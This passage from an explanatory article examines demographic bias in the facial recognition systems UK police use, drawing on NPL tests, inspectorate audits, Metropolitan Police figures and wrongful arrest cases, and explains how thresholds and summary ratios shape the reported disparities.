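With a threshold of 0.30 for the first group and 0.34 for the second, both have about 9 false matches per million, but the second group has more than three times as many misses. If its same-person scores were 0.04 higher, as its different-person scores are, the higher threshold would cause no extra misses.

Using a different threshold for each group is difficult because the system must first know which group a person belongs to. NIST notes that a system usually cannot adjust itself to the person in the photograph. Police could have an operator or a classifier assign the group, but either can be wrong, people of mixed ancestry may fit none of the categories, and explicitly treating people differently by race raises legal objections.

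*FairCal* (Salvador and colleagues, 2022) avoids group labels by sorting embeddings into clusters and adjusting the scores within each cluster. A search system could also use its own list to adjust scores, since a high score is weaker evidence of a match when the face fairly closely resembles hundreds of entries. Grother and colleagues mention the list as a resource available to search algorithms but not to one-to-one algorithms.

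Raising the threshold for everybody is simpler. In the table, a common threshold of 0.34 reduces the second group's false matches from about 100 to 9 per million. The ratio between the groups' false match rates grows from 11 to 15, but far fewer people are falsely matched. The higher threshold also causes more misses in both groups, which UK police forces objected to.

### The search of the UK Police National Database

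Police in the UK compare images from street cameras, phones and doorbells with about 19 million custody photographs. They run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, to test the German company Cognitec's face recognition algorithm, which the police use for these searches, and published the results in December 2025.

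A news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database quotes NPL's false positive identification rates at a lower threshold.

| Subjects | FPIR |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

At these rates, 1,000 searches in each group for people who are not on the list would produce an average of 0.4 false alarms for white subjects, 40 for Asian subjects and 55 for Black subjects. Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance* reports that the differences were statistically significant.

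The 5.5% FPIR for all Black subjects is an average across men and women, and the rate for women was 25 times the rate for men. That average implies that slightly more than half of the Black subjects in the test were women. If nine in ten real searches were for men, the average FPIR for Black people would be about 1.4%. That would still be about 34 times the rate for white subjects in the test, and the risk to any one Black woman would not change.

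The size of the reported gap also depends on the summary measure. The rate for Black subjects is 138 times the rate for white subjects, but only 5.7 times the geometric mean of the three ethnic groups and 1.7 times their ordinary mean. NIST's tables include all three kinds of ratio. A reader who saw only the ratio to the ordinary mean would conclude that the groups differed very little.

#### The higher threshold and its reversal

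Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which according to its documents significantly reduced the bias by race, age and sex. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they had fewer leads, and the council reversed its order the following month.

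Some of the candidates missing after the fall from 56% to 14% would have been the wrong people, so the fall does not measure how many correct matches the police lost. The police inspectorate later confirmed that both false positives and successful matches had declined. An outsider would need the numbers of both for each group to judge the trade-off.

The Home Office says that, at the setting police use, the search returned the right person in over 99% of cases where that person was on the test list. It says the bias arises in "a limited set of circumstances". But the Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using, so outsiders could not know which of NPL's false positive rates applied to real searches.

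The data regulator, the ICO, was also unaware of the problem. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator before late November 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

#### People as a safeguard

The Home Office's main defence is that the algorithm makes no decisions. A trained operator examines the candidates, and an investigating officer must then look for other evidence. After the test, police reissued their guidance on these checks.

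Human reviewers can remove many false matches, but the task is hard because the search selects the most similar faces from millions, and a wrong candidate may look very like the suspect. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people's ability to compare faces varies and is sometimes poor. Reviewers also see more wrong candidates for the groups with higher FPIRs, so they would wrongly confirm more people from those groups even if they were equally accurate for every group.

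His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, examined these safeguards in a November 2026 report. The inspectors found that some officers lacked a basic understanding of retrospective facial recognition (RFR), the police term for searching with an image after an event. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the report: "Some investigators didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". The inspectors also found a small number of cases in which too much reliance on the software led to inappropriate action.

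Audits were equally weak. Forces must check 1% of their search records, but of the 43 forces in England and Wales, only two had audited the correct number. Ten had audited more than required, seven had no auditor, two had auditors without access to the database, and 22 had sent incomplete figures or none.

In *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, the inspectorate HMICFRS acknowledges that the police have taken steps against algorithm bias but calls for further steps to reduce the risk of wrongful arrest. It also found that the searches included custody photographs that forces should have deleted. By the FPIR formula, each of these photographs increases the chance of a false match, and the person in it may have no conviction.

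According to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, the inspectors could not establish whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. This offers little reassurance, because many forces kept too few records to evaluate their searches.

#### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from IDEMIA, one of the leaders in NIST's tests, to replace Cognitec's. NPL tested it too, and the Home Office says police can use it at settings with no significant demographic variation. The Home Office had planned an operational test for early 2026, but in November 2026 Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reported that police would get the algorithm the following year.

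"No significant variation" means that the test did not detect a difference larger than chance could explain. If one group's FPIR is 0.01% and another's is 0.1%, 1,000 searches for each group would produce an average of 0.1 and 1 false alarms, too few to reveal the tenfold difference. The strength of the finding therefore depends on the number of searches, and the finding applies only at the tested settings. If police forces again ask for a lower threshold to get more leads, somebody will have to measure the differences at that threshold.

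### Two evaluations of Essex Police's cameras

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people and alerts officers to possible matches. Its main measure of success is the true positive identification rate (TPIR), the share of people on the watchlist whom the system identifies when they pass. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* describes two evaluations of the software Essex Police used, which came from the Israeli company Corsight. The evaluations gave very different TPIRs at the same threshold of 55.

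| | NPL | University of Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| TPIR | 89% | 50.7% |
| Test material | Dataset from NPL's earlier test of NEC software | Paid actors at Essex Police deployments |
| False alarms | 1 in 5,700 with 18,000 people listed | Extremely rare |
| Differences in TPIR between groups | Not statistically significant | Higher for men and for Black participants |

In NPL's test, the false alarm rate changed with watchlist size as the formula predicts. Reducing the list from 18,000 people to 1,800 lowered the rate tenfold, to 1 in 57,000. Both rates correspond to an FMR of about one in 100 million.

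List size does not explain the difference in TPIR, since NPL's figure was the same for both lists. The source of the images is a more likely cause. NPL reused a dataset from its test of NEC's software, so its result does not reflect Essex Police's own camera positions, lighting or crowds. A field trial measures the whole system, so it counts a miss when a wanted person looks down, somebody else blocks the view, or the camera takes a picture more blurred than the recogniser is designed to handle.

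The software may also have differed. Cambridge collected its data between January and June 2025, while NPL published its evaluation of a version called Apollo 4 in March 2026, after the force had worked with the supplier on an update. Nobody appears to have run both versions on the same images, so it is unclear how much of the 38-point gap comes from street conditions and how much from the software.

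#### Why the group effects may differ

NPL's TPIRs ranged from 86% for white men to 94% for Black men, but the variation was not significant at the 5% level. Chance could easily produce a gap of eight points between two groups of 80 people, but would very rarely do so between two groups of 400. NPL's result is therefore compatible both with no difference and with the system being moderately better at finding Black men, which is the direction of the difference that Cambridge found.

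Whether a higher TPIR means better treatment depends on its cause. If an algorithm gives higher scores to all pairs of Black faces, it will find more of the Black people on the watchlist but also produce more false alarms for Black passers-by. NIST illustrates this with two groups at one threshold, where the group with fewer misses has the higher FPIR. False identifications in Cambridge's trial were too rare for a useful comparison between groups, so the trial could not show whether this was happening in Essex.

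The force paused its deployments after a first study indicated potential bias. Its last deployment before the pause, the 77th, was on 26 August 2025. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms that the pause came before the regulator's audit. In March 2026 the force said it had revised its procedures and was confident about resuming deployments.

#### A threshold from another company's test

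Essex Police had also justified its settings with evidence about different software. Its impact assessment said that a threshold of "0.6 or above" would give equal false positive rates across groups. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from NPL's test of NeoFace V4, an NEC algorithm used in London and South Wales.

A threshold is meaningful only for the algorithm that produced the scores, as the two photographs of John Lennon showed. Rescaling 0.6 to 60 would not solve the problem, because Corsight's scores for strangers have their own distribution, and its scores may be higher or lower for different groups. Essex Police could have found a suitable threshold only by testing Corsight's software, preferably on images from the force's own cameras.

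### What the Metropolitan Police's figures leave out

London's Metropolitan Police publishes figures from real deployments instead of staged tests. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, at a match threshold of 0.6. The deployments led to 962 arrests.

About 99.5% of the alerts were therefore correct. This figure leaves out wanted people who walked past without triggering an alert, so it is not the TPIR. Systems with very different miss rates could produce the same 2,067 correct alerts.

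| TPIR | Wanted people who passed | Correct alerts | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | about 2,320 | 2,067 | about 255 |
| 50.7% | about 4,080 | 2,067 | about 2,010 |

Both TPIRs were measured on Essex Police's software, so the table does not estimate misses in London. A police force cannot count misses in ordinary use because it does not know which people on the watchlist walked past unrecognised. To count them, it would have to add volunteers to the watchlist and send them past the cameras, as Cambridge did with actors.

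The ten false alerts are also too few to compare false alarm rates between groups reliably. A comparison would require knowing how many people from each group passed the cameras and how many of them triggered a false alert. Essex Police's earlier claim of one false alert in more than 383,000 match attempts suggests that false alarms were rare, but it too does not measure misses and cannot show that the groups had equal rates.

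Searches of recorded images are just as hard to judge from successes. The Metropolitan Police identified 10,431 of 17,760 unknown suspects in the year to March 2025, according to figures released to a former detective, Mike Neville, and reported in New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). Software identified 2,126 of these suspects and people identified the others. The software did not necessarily fail on those others, since officers may have recognised some suspects before anyone ran a search.

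### When a false match reaches a person

A false alarm on the street, unlike one in a test, can lead to a stop or an arrest. Thames Valley Police's software matched Alvi Choudhury, aged 26, to footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes. Officers arrested him at his home in Southampton, about 100 miles away, although he said he had never visited Milton Keynes. Big Brother Watch says the police held him for nine hours. In London, live cameras wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime. He was not arrested, but he says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity, and he brought a legal case against the police.

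Shops have caused similar harm. NIST cites the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system, according to the US Federal Trade Commission, produced thousands of false matches. In 2023 the commission banned the company for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance.

Individual cases cannot show whether displaced scores, a poor image or a careless officer caused the error. Investigators could narrow down the cause by recording the score, threshold, image quality and other candidates for every search that leads to an arrest. They could then check how often strangers from the same group reach that score on images of similar quality. Without those records, neither the police nor the person arrested can tell how strong the match was.
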